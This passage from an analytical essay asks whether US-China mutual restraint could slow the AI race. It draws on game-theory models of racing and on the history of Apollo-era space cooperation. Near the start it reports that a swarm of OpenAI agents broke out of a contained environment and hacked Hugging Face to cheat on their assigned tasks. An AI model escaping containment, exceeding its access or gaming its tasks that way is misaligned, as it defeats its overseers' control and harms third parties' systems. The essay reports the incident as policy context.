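# Can mutual restraint slow the AI race between the United States and China? A comparison with the space race

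## The two races and the kinds of restraint

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and their companies compete to build the most capable systems. People in both countries say that neither can slow down alone, because the other would pull ahead. The two may still be able to slow down together through mutual restraint, in which each rival holds back on condition that the other does. Rivals can do this under a treaty, through an informal understanding, or by one side taking steps that the other matches. The United States and the Soviet Union tried mutual restraint with nuclear weapons and, more loosely, in space, so their rivalry is a natural place to look for evidence.

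In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown in how fast the best models improve. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, attributes the timing to two events. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Anthropic had also just reported that some users were trying to get its model's help with research that could lead to biological weapons. Martin doubts that agreement among the companies will be enough, because each fears that a rival would exploit its slowdown. He likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in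 which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The same fear applies on a larger scale to Chinese developers, since no deal among American companies binds them.

### The contest in space and the contest in AI

The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In April 1961 the Soviets sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space. Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to a Moon landing, which the Apollo programme achieved in July 1969. Both governments funded and directed the contest. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and by then the race was effectively over.

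The AI race has no such finish line, and most of the competitors are companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones, including DeepSeek. The governments still treat the race as a national contest. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that the outcome "will shape the global balance of power for decades".

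In an arms race, each rival builds up a capability mainly because the other does. The AI contest fits that description only in part. American companies would race one another even if China had no AI industry, and Martin points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason to keep up the pace. But each country does also fear the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against American chip policy, calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy because each government acts on the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate, and each sees the other's actions as proof.

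### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by that measure American developers have built every top-scoring model since 2023. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match an American model's score, with a range of four to 14 months. OpenAI's o3, for instance, came out in April 2025 and scored about 147. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September, and by November Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

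That series ends in December 2025. For 2026 the nearest equivalent is a comparison between open-weight and closed models. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The comparison covers every country, but Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was by far the largest open-weight model to that date and ranked third among all models on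 the Artificial Analysis index. Four months is therefore a fair rough figure for the Chinese lag among released models. The true gap is larger, by an amount outsiders cannot measure, because American companies also have models they have not released.

Newspapers more often give the gap as a percentage, and it has been shrinking. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the story. Percentages like these show the direction of change better than the size of the gap. In the March 2026 leaderboard scores that The Next Web (2026) drew from Stanford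 University's AI Index, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464. The difference is under 3 percent, but that percentage means little because the leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, on a scale that, like the one for chess ratings, has no meaningful zero. A 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

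The gap also depends on the task. According to *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a June assessment by the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chinese models have come close to American ones or passed them in Chinese conversation, document reading and short video. The assessment put China one to two years from catching up on long programming jobs, where a model must work for hours across many files without losing track. That weakness matters more than most because these jobs are a large part of AI research.

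The American lead is much wider in compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. According to Epoch AI, the total compute in newly sold chips doubles every nine months. The 10 percent figure understates the compute that Chinese developers have had, since they also rent American chips in other countries, which a US rule of 19 November 2026 aims to restrict.

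China stays within months of the frontier with a tenth of the compute, partly by using that compute efficiently and partly by learning from American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor" and says such companies can make up ground through more efficient use of what they have. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking the practice, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that the next flagship model from Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was behind schedule partly for that reason.

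*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the question that matters for a slowdown is what the gap would become if the United States slowed. Some Chinese capability is homegrown and would keep advancing. The rest derives from American models and smuggled American chips, and a slower American frontier would leave less to copy. The Z.AI delay suggests that the derived part is substantial, although the evidence is one anonymous account, and in the same week Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size.

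China's strength in open-weight models raises a separate difficulty, because an agreement can stop the release of the next model but cannot recall weights that people around the world have already copied. Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, according to Hugging Face figures that Huxiu cites.

### Why the pace of development matters

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Those successors then do the same work better, so each generation can arrive sooner than the last. This has begun to a degree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the company's own model wrote most of it. The paper acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate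 the gain in productivity.

Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check all the reasoning.

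A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the research behind it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

- Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half. If compute grows no faster than before and total progress doubles, methods must improve three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
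- Easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher speed, which pushes the requirement up again, to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the process compounds, a simple extrapolation puts AI far beyond human ability within a year. One company's recent trend is limited evidence for such a large claim, but METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

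If AI progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lead over a rival represents as much progress as a 14-month lead did before, and during a two-year negotiation, capabilities advance as much as they would have in four years at the previous pace. This strengthens the case for slowing down, because safety research and government have less time to keep up. It also increases the temptation to race, because a developer whose models speed up its own research may pull away from everyone else.

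### From hotlines to a halt

Restraint can take several forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Talks and hotlines. Governments explain their intentions, warn each other of accidents and keep a line open for a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both went on building missiles.
2. Bans on particular uses. Both sides keep developing the technology but promise not to put it to some purpose, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision.
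3. Shared safety standards. Developers in both countries test their models for the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and fix what they find. The Cairo Review describes a beginning: after a British summit in 2023 several governments founded AI safety institutes to develop such tests with the companies, and China presented its own counterpart in Paris in February 2025.
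4. Limits on the rate of progress, or pacing. Capabilities go on improving, but more slowly. The two governments might, for example, cap the compute that goes into training any one model and raise the cap on a schedule.
5. A halt. Neither side trains a more capable model until both agree to resume.

Only pacing and a halt would slow the race. The other kinds of restraint would make it less dangerous. An agreement slows the race if it keeps a developer that obeys it in full from training its next, more capable model as soon as it is able to. A hotline or a ban on certain uses would not do this. Safety standards might, depending on what they require. Two weeks of tests before release would barely slow a developer, but a rule that it must prove it can control its current model before training the next one might delay it by a year. Such a rule is a form of pacing, even if the agreement calls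 it a safety standard.

Making the race less dangerous is worthwhile even if the race does not slow down. The Cairo Review warns that if either government came to believe the other was close to a decisive breakthrough, it might consider attacking the data centres doing the work. A hotline and regular talks address that danger. They do nothing about models improving faster than anyone learns to control them, which is the problem that Amodei and the other company leaders raised. Pacing would help with that problem, provided that developers used the extra time for safety work. Martin explains that advocates prefer pacing to an indefinite halt because many in the industry believe someone will build the technology sooner or later. On this view, the realistic aim is to slow development enough for the safeguards to catch up.

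American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, may well slow Chinese development, but they are not mutual restraint because they do not require American companies to slow down.

### Military AI and frontier AI

Military AI means systems built for war, such as software that picks out targets, steers drones or advises commanders. Frontier models are general-purpose products built by civilian companies. The Cairo Review says that the developers of China's most advanced models have little or no connection with its armed forces. American officials have justified chip controls on the opposite assumption, that civilian technology in China flows readily to the military. Both views can be partly right, since a model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army.

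Even so, an agreement that restrains one race may not affect the other. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not stop AI companies in either country from training new models. A cap on training compute would hold back the largest general models, but armies could still put small models, which need far less compute, into any number of drones.

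## When slowing down pays for both sides

A government will keep to a slowdown only if it expects to do better that way than by racing. Many people doubt that this could ever be true for the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in the forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*). Such doubts usually rest on the prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, traces the dilemma to work done there in the 1950s. In the story behind the name, police question two partners in crime separately. Each betrays the other for a shorter sentence, though both would serve less time if neither did.

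The AI race has that structure only if racing is fairly safe. As racing becomes more dangerous, the advantage of racing while the other side holds back shrinks and eventually disappears.

### A worked example

Suppose that two countries each choose whether to race or to slow down, with these results:

- A country that wins the race safely gets 10, and the loser gets 0.
- If both slow down, each gets 6. They share the benefits of AI and neither dominates the other.
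- A disaster, such as AI systems escaping human control, leaves both countries with −10, whoever caused it.
- If only one country races, it wins, and the chance of disaster is p. If both race, each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is q.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If one country races alone, the probability of disaster is p. The racing country gets 10 without a disaster and −10 with one, for an average of 10 − 20p. The country that slowed down gets 0 or −10, for an average of −10p. If both race, the probability of disaster is q. Each country averages 5 without a disaster and gets −10 with one, for an overall average of 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. The table gives these averages for three levels of danger.

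| What a country gets if | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.3 | p = 0.3, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both slow down | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| it races and the rival slows | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| it slows and the rival races | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| both race | 3.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Slowing is always better |

When the danger is 10 percent, a country does better by racing whether its rival slows (8 against 6) or races (3.5 against −1). Both therefore race and get 3.5 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed.

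At 30 percent the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait, and will otherwise go after a hare. A country now prefers to slow down if its rival does (a payoff of 6 against 4) and to race if its rival races (0.5 against −3).

If a second racer doubles the danger from 30 to 60 percent, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, because even losing the race (a payoff of −3) is better than joining it (−4).

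A joint slowdown becomes stable when the expected value of racing alone falls to 6. Solving 10 − 20p = 6 gives p = (10 − 6)/(10 + 10) = 0.2, so above a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither country gains by breaking the slowdown. The numerator is what a country gains by winning instead of sharing, and the denominator is the difference in value between victory and disaster. A worse disaster therefore lowers the threshold. If disaster is valued at −30 instead of −10, the threshold is 10 percent, and at −100 it is under 4 percent. Two people can therefore agree on the odds of disaster and still disagree about which game the countries are playing, if one pictures a severe accident and the other human extinction.

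A country needs a much stronger reason to slow down alone. Against a rival that races anyway, it does better by slowing down only if −10p is greater than 5 − 15q. This never happens if p and q are equal, because the rival has already created all the danger and joining in adds none. If p is 0.3, q has to exceed 0.53. The usual claim that either country would be worse off slowing down by itself is therefore right over most of the range, including the part where both would benefit from slowing down together.

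The example's assumption that a joint slowdown is perfectly safe favours restraint. If the slowdown still carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, it would be worth 5.2 instead of 6, and the threshold would rise from 20 to 24 percent.

### How much trust a slowdown needs

In a stag hunt, a country's choice depends on the probability, t, that it thinks its rival will slow down. With p and q both at 0.3, slowing down scores 9t − 3 on average and racing scores 3.5t + 0.5, so slowing down is better once t passes 64 percent. That threshold falls to 43 percent if the danger is 40 percent, and to 29 percent if the danger is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. The checks have to make each side confident enough that the other will slow down, and the more dangerous the race is, the less confidence each side needs.

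Confidence is easy to lose, though, because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safe make its rival less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. As Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) summarise it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI capabilities are hard to tell apart in this way because the same data centre can train a model that finds and repairs weaknesses in a country's own networks and a model that attacks another country's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may judge the same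 balance of power differently.

Suppose both governments would honour a slowdown, but one builds extra data centres in case the other does not. The second government sees the construction, and its confidence that the first will honour the slowdown falls from 70 percent to 50. At a danger of 30 percent, the second government now does better to race. When it does, the first concludes that it was right to build the data centres, although neither government wanted this outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this feedback, which the Cairo Review described as a self-fulfilling prophecy, to argue against racing on the assumption that the other side will.

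What it takes to sustain mutual restraint depends on which game the two countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it fully trusts the other, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to remove the temptation. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show it too, so reassurance can be enough.

### Why racers cut corners, and how information matters

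The worked example treats the chance of disaster as a fixed number, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives it from the competitors' choices. In its model, each team has a level of skill it cannot change and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

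Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' skill can make the race in the model more dangerous. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and each has a skill between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own skill, and to 42 percent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows no one's skill has little reason to cut corners, because doing so certainly adds danger and the team can't tell whether the extra speed would change the result. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, because that is how it can stay ahead. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

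Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous also depends on how much luck affects the result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the better performer's chance of winning rises with the decisiveness of the race. A lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and over 99 percent at 10. When decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main simulation, the race is more dangerous if states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Below that level, knowing each other's capabilities is safer, because states that see a wide gap compete less hard and states that see a narrow one gain little from cutting corners.

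The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the benefit of openness. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviets had only four missiles, when it had 40 itself.

American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other's released models, and the gap between them is a matter of months. If a lead of that size will decide who dominates, the two countries are in the most dangerous part of both models of the race. If it will decide little, published test scores help keep the race calm. Inspections under an agreement could also increase the pressure to cut corners if they revealed how capable a rival's models were. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether the rival had kept within a limit.

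The competitors in both models can take more care, but they cannot agree to stop. Both models also assume that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. An American or Chinese leader who thought AI might kill everyone would reject that assumption, and the later models drop it.

### When danger turns the race into a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman take the case for racing on its own terms. They grant that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational and care most about their own survival. Three dangers follow from those premises:

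- A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the project before its completion.
- An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.
- The few people in charge of it would have the same power over their own country, which could end democracy there.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither built superintelligence, which makes the race a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). They think any more than negligible chance of disaster is enough to create this preference, but that holds only if the disaster is bad enough. In the worked example, a 10 percent danger still leaves a prisoner's dilemma unless disaster scores below −30. States that fear for their survival may well score it that low, but they also dread defeat, and Katzke and Futerman count being at a rival's mercy as no better than disaster.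 If losing scores −10 instead of 0, the race still becomes a stag hunt at a danger of 20 percent, but at a danger of 30 percent, the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back rises from 64 percent to 78 percent. Fear for survival therefore makes a joint slowdown more attractive but also makes it riskier to slow down first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt, but by a different argument. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They start from payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and revise them in stages. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

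| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings many catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table is a prisoner's dilemma, and the last is a stag hunt. The game changes because they doubt that victory would bring domination and count what cooperation adds, such as joint safety research and less risk of war. Catastrophic risk does not change the game, because they subtract it only when both countries race. This lowers the value of a race between the two from 2 to 1, but racing alone is still worth 4, more than holding back together. In the worked example, the danger of one country racing alone is what makes a joint slowdown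 stable. If a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, their argument is stronger than it appears in their table. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a model meant to be neutral between the two camps and got a compatible answer. In the model, both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the risks are larger, both may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

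*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the value of winning safely, before self-interest favours halting. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to join a moratorium, a temporary halt to make development safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that halts has none.

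For two evenly matched states, when the winner takes everything and skill largely determines who wins, the threshold is 1.6 times. Above that, each state prefers to halt if the other does. A state would halt while the other raced only above 8.9 times. Between those figures, the two states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to do what the other does. If the winner takes only 70 percent of the advantage, a joint halt becomes stable at 0.8 times. The threshold is also about 0.8 if the outcome is twice as uncertain, since speed is then less likely to bring victory.

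These requirements are modest. A leader who thought a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good would support a joint halt in all of these cases. But the result depends on the assumption that a halt removes the danger completely, which nobody can guarantee.

### Leaders and laggards

The two countries are not evenly matched, and a lead changes what each of them wants. In the worked example with a 10 percent danger, if one country would win four races out of five, racing is worth 6.2 to the leader, more than the 6 it would get from slowing down together. The leader therefore has no reason to sign an agreement, while the laggard, which gets only 0.8 from racing, would gladly sign one.

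The laggard can also be the one that resists slowing down. Suppose the leader would win 85 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader would then halt if its rival did too, because a joint halt preserves its lead. The laggard joins only if a catastrophe is at least 3.4 times as bad as victory is good, since racing while the leader waits is its best chance of getting ahead. When the ratio is between 2 and 3.4, the leader halts even alone and the laggard races past it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. This result differs from the worked example's because the countries there share the benefits equally when they slow down, while in Roussel and colleagues' model they resume the contest from where they stood. The country behind therefore has reason to resist a slowdown that preserves the gap, while the country ahead has reason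 to resist one that closes it.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest is the best time for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call the race off. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because rivals who are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety if they race, and therefore also the strongest reason to agree not to.

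Goldstein and Salib make an exception for races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the leading country should keep racing. Recursive self-improvement could create such a race, and much of the American case for staying ahead assumes that it will.

### Where the models are weakest

The least realistic assumption in most of these models is that both governments see the same danger. Suppose that Washington puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 30. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would keep to a slowdown if Washington did, but once Washington races, Beijing gets 0.5 from racing and −3 from slowing down, so it races too. One government's low estimate is therefore enough to make both race. Even if both privately put the chance at 30 percent, they will race if each believes the other's figure is 10.

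Disagreement on this scale is likely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If specialists are that divided, governments can easily end up on opposite sides of a threshold. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have neither experience nor concrete evidence of it. Tests that both governments trusted would therefore improve safety and could also change which game the two sides believe they are in.

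Leaders may also want to win for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in which victory is the whole point. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that technology races bring prestige, and that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on its space agency in the mid-1960s. If prestige adds 4 points to the value of winning in the worked example, the danger needed for a stag hunt rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. A danger of 30 percent would then leave the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma.

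Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their countries' developers, but in the United States developers mostly direct themselves. A company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does to others. If a disaster would mean a loss of 2 points for a company and 10 for its country, the company's threshold is 33 percent and the country's is 20. Between those figures, the company wants to race when its country would be better off slowing down. The number of competitors also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows anyone's skill, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent if enmity and the range of skill stay the same. A government can deal with both problems at home by imposing the same limit on all its companies, but no authority can impose a limit on two governments. Governments also have internal rivalries,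 and Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces an election every four years may prefer a quick success to a safer policy whose benefits come later.

When the race is repeated, the threat of retaliation can sustain a slowdown even in a prisoner's dilemma. The single-choice models treat the race as one event, but developers release a new generation of AI models every few months, and each release gives a country a chance to respond to what its rival did last time. Suppose that the 10 percent version of the example recurs in every generation. A country that breaks the slowdown gets 8 instead of 6 in that round, a gain of 2 points. If its rival then races in every later round, it gets 3.5 instead of 6 each time, a loss of 2.5. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off on average once the chance of another round exceeds 44 percent.

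The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement only if the other side discovers cheating in time to respond, and only if no single round settles the contest. A country that expected the next generation of models to bring a decisive lead would not fear retaliation afterwards. Faster progress makes both conditions harder to meet, so retaliation supports an early agreement better than a late one. However, danger may also grow over time, which would give both sides more reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a series of games in which the risks of misuse and loss of control accumulate, which can create conditions for cooperation.

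Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also strike bargains in which each gives up something different. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because either country can respond to a breach, the leader by ending the sharing and the trailing country by resuming the work.

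## The race to the Moon and the offers to share it

Nine days after he asked Congress to send Americans to the Moon, Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and suggested that their countries go together. He repeated the offer in public in 1963. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, argues that historians who present the contest as pure rivalry have neglected its cooperative side. A joint landing would have been a form of mutual restraint and would have removed the main reason to hurry. There was a real chance of one, though probably a smaller chance than Khrushchev's son later suggested.

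### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 on an R-7, an intercontinental missile, with the satellite in place of its warhead. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets had pulled far ahead in missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, although the United States was in fact ahead.

Fear of missiles explains why Americans cared about space, but not why they went to the Moon, because a rocket big enough for a lunar landing takes too long to fuel to make a good weapon. A landing did offer prestige, which a 1958 White House statement, reprinted in The Black Vault's *Exploring the Unknown*, had already listed alongside curiosity and defence as a reason for going into space. President Dwight Eisenhower was not willing to spend much on prestige. In December 1960, according to The Black Vault, he remarked that he "couldn't care less whether a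 man ever reached the moon".

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the American civilian space agency, wanted to go to the Moon anyway. According to the historian John Logsdon, its planners chose a landing as their goal in mid-1959 without political instructions. NASA's documentary history records that one of them, George Low, favoured the goal partly because it would be "easier to sell". So some Americans would have pushed for a Moon programme even without a Soviet rival, but they did not have a president's support.

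Yuri Gagarin's flight on 12 April 1961 changed that. Eight days later Kennedy ordered a review of the space programme. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) identified a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. The choice made sense because a landing needed a far larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter less.

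A guess about Soviet plans also influenced the deadline. NASA first proposed a landing in 1967. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* cites evidence that American leaders chose that year because they expected a spectacular Soviet feat for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. NASA's head, James Webb, then persuaded the White House to promise a landing by the end of the decade, which gave his engineers two more years.

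Khrushchev wanted prestige too, and presented each Soviet first as proof that communism worked. Those firsts had cost him little because they used a missile he was already building, but a Moon landing would be expensive. His son Sergei, an engineer who worked on Soviet missiles and spacecraft, recalls in The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019) that Khrushchev saw the American figure of about $20 billion and decided to let the Americans go alone. He preferred to spend the money on raising living standards.

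### Vienna and the first agreement

Space was a minor subject when Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that Laos had been the most important topic on the first day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Still, he twice raised the idea of cooperating in space. The public did not learn of this until September 1963, according to The Space Review. Khrushchev initially said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament would have to come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

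Sergei Khrushchev gives another reason in The World. His father, he says, feared that American engineers working beside Soviet ones would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, and that the discovery might tempt Washington into a first strike.

The two explanations fit together. Sharing rockets meant revealing missiles to the other side, and the Soviet Union had far fewer than it let the world believe. Openness would have calmed the Americans, but Khrushchev was relying on their alarm to deter an attack. American satellites had exposed the shortage by the autumn of 1961, so he had less to hide when the offer came again.

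The next attempt at cooperation left out rockets. In February 1962 Khrushchev congratulated Kennedy after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, and Kennedy replied that the two countries should work together. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the State Department to produce "new and concrete proposals" promptly. Kennedy sent Khrushchev a list of projects on 7 March, and Khrushchev responded favourably on 20 March.

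Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, negotiated with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Dryden was unsure whether Kennedy wanted real cooperation or good publicity, so he asked the State Department. Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's history of its dealings with the Soviets, reports that an official assured him Kennedy would go as far as the Soviets would.

On 8 June 1962 the two men agreed on three projects:

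- Weather satellites. Each country would send the other its cloud photographs over a new link between Washington and Moscow, and they would coordinate later launches.
- The Earth's magnetic field. Each would launch a satellite to measure it and share the results.
- Communications. Soviet scientists would exchange test signals with the Jodrell Bank observatory in England by bouncing them off Echo II, an American balloon satellite.

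Each country would build and launch its own equipment, and neither would see the inside of the other's rockets. This separation made the agreement possible, but also meant it had almost no effect on the race. Blagonravov had said during the talks that current programmes were too far along to coordinate.

Even these modest projects went slowly. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 delayed the announcement until December, and the detailed terms took effect only in August 1963. Dryden then sent Blagonravov a list of urgent tasks and waited almost four months for a reply. NASA complained in a January 1964 report to the White House that the Soviets had missed most of their deadlines, though they had observed Echo II as promised. The report also noted that Blagonravov's colleagues seemed to be one step removed from the people who ran the Soviet space programme. The scientists could agree to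 share data but could not make commitments on behalf of the rocket designers.

### Kennedy's offer at the United Nations

In private, Kennedy still wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In a meeting he secretly recorded in November 1962, he told Webb that this was the priority, according to the JFK Library's *James E. Webb's Career*.

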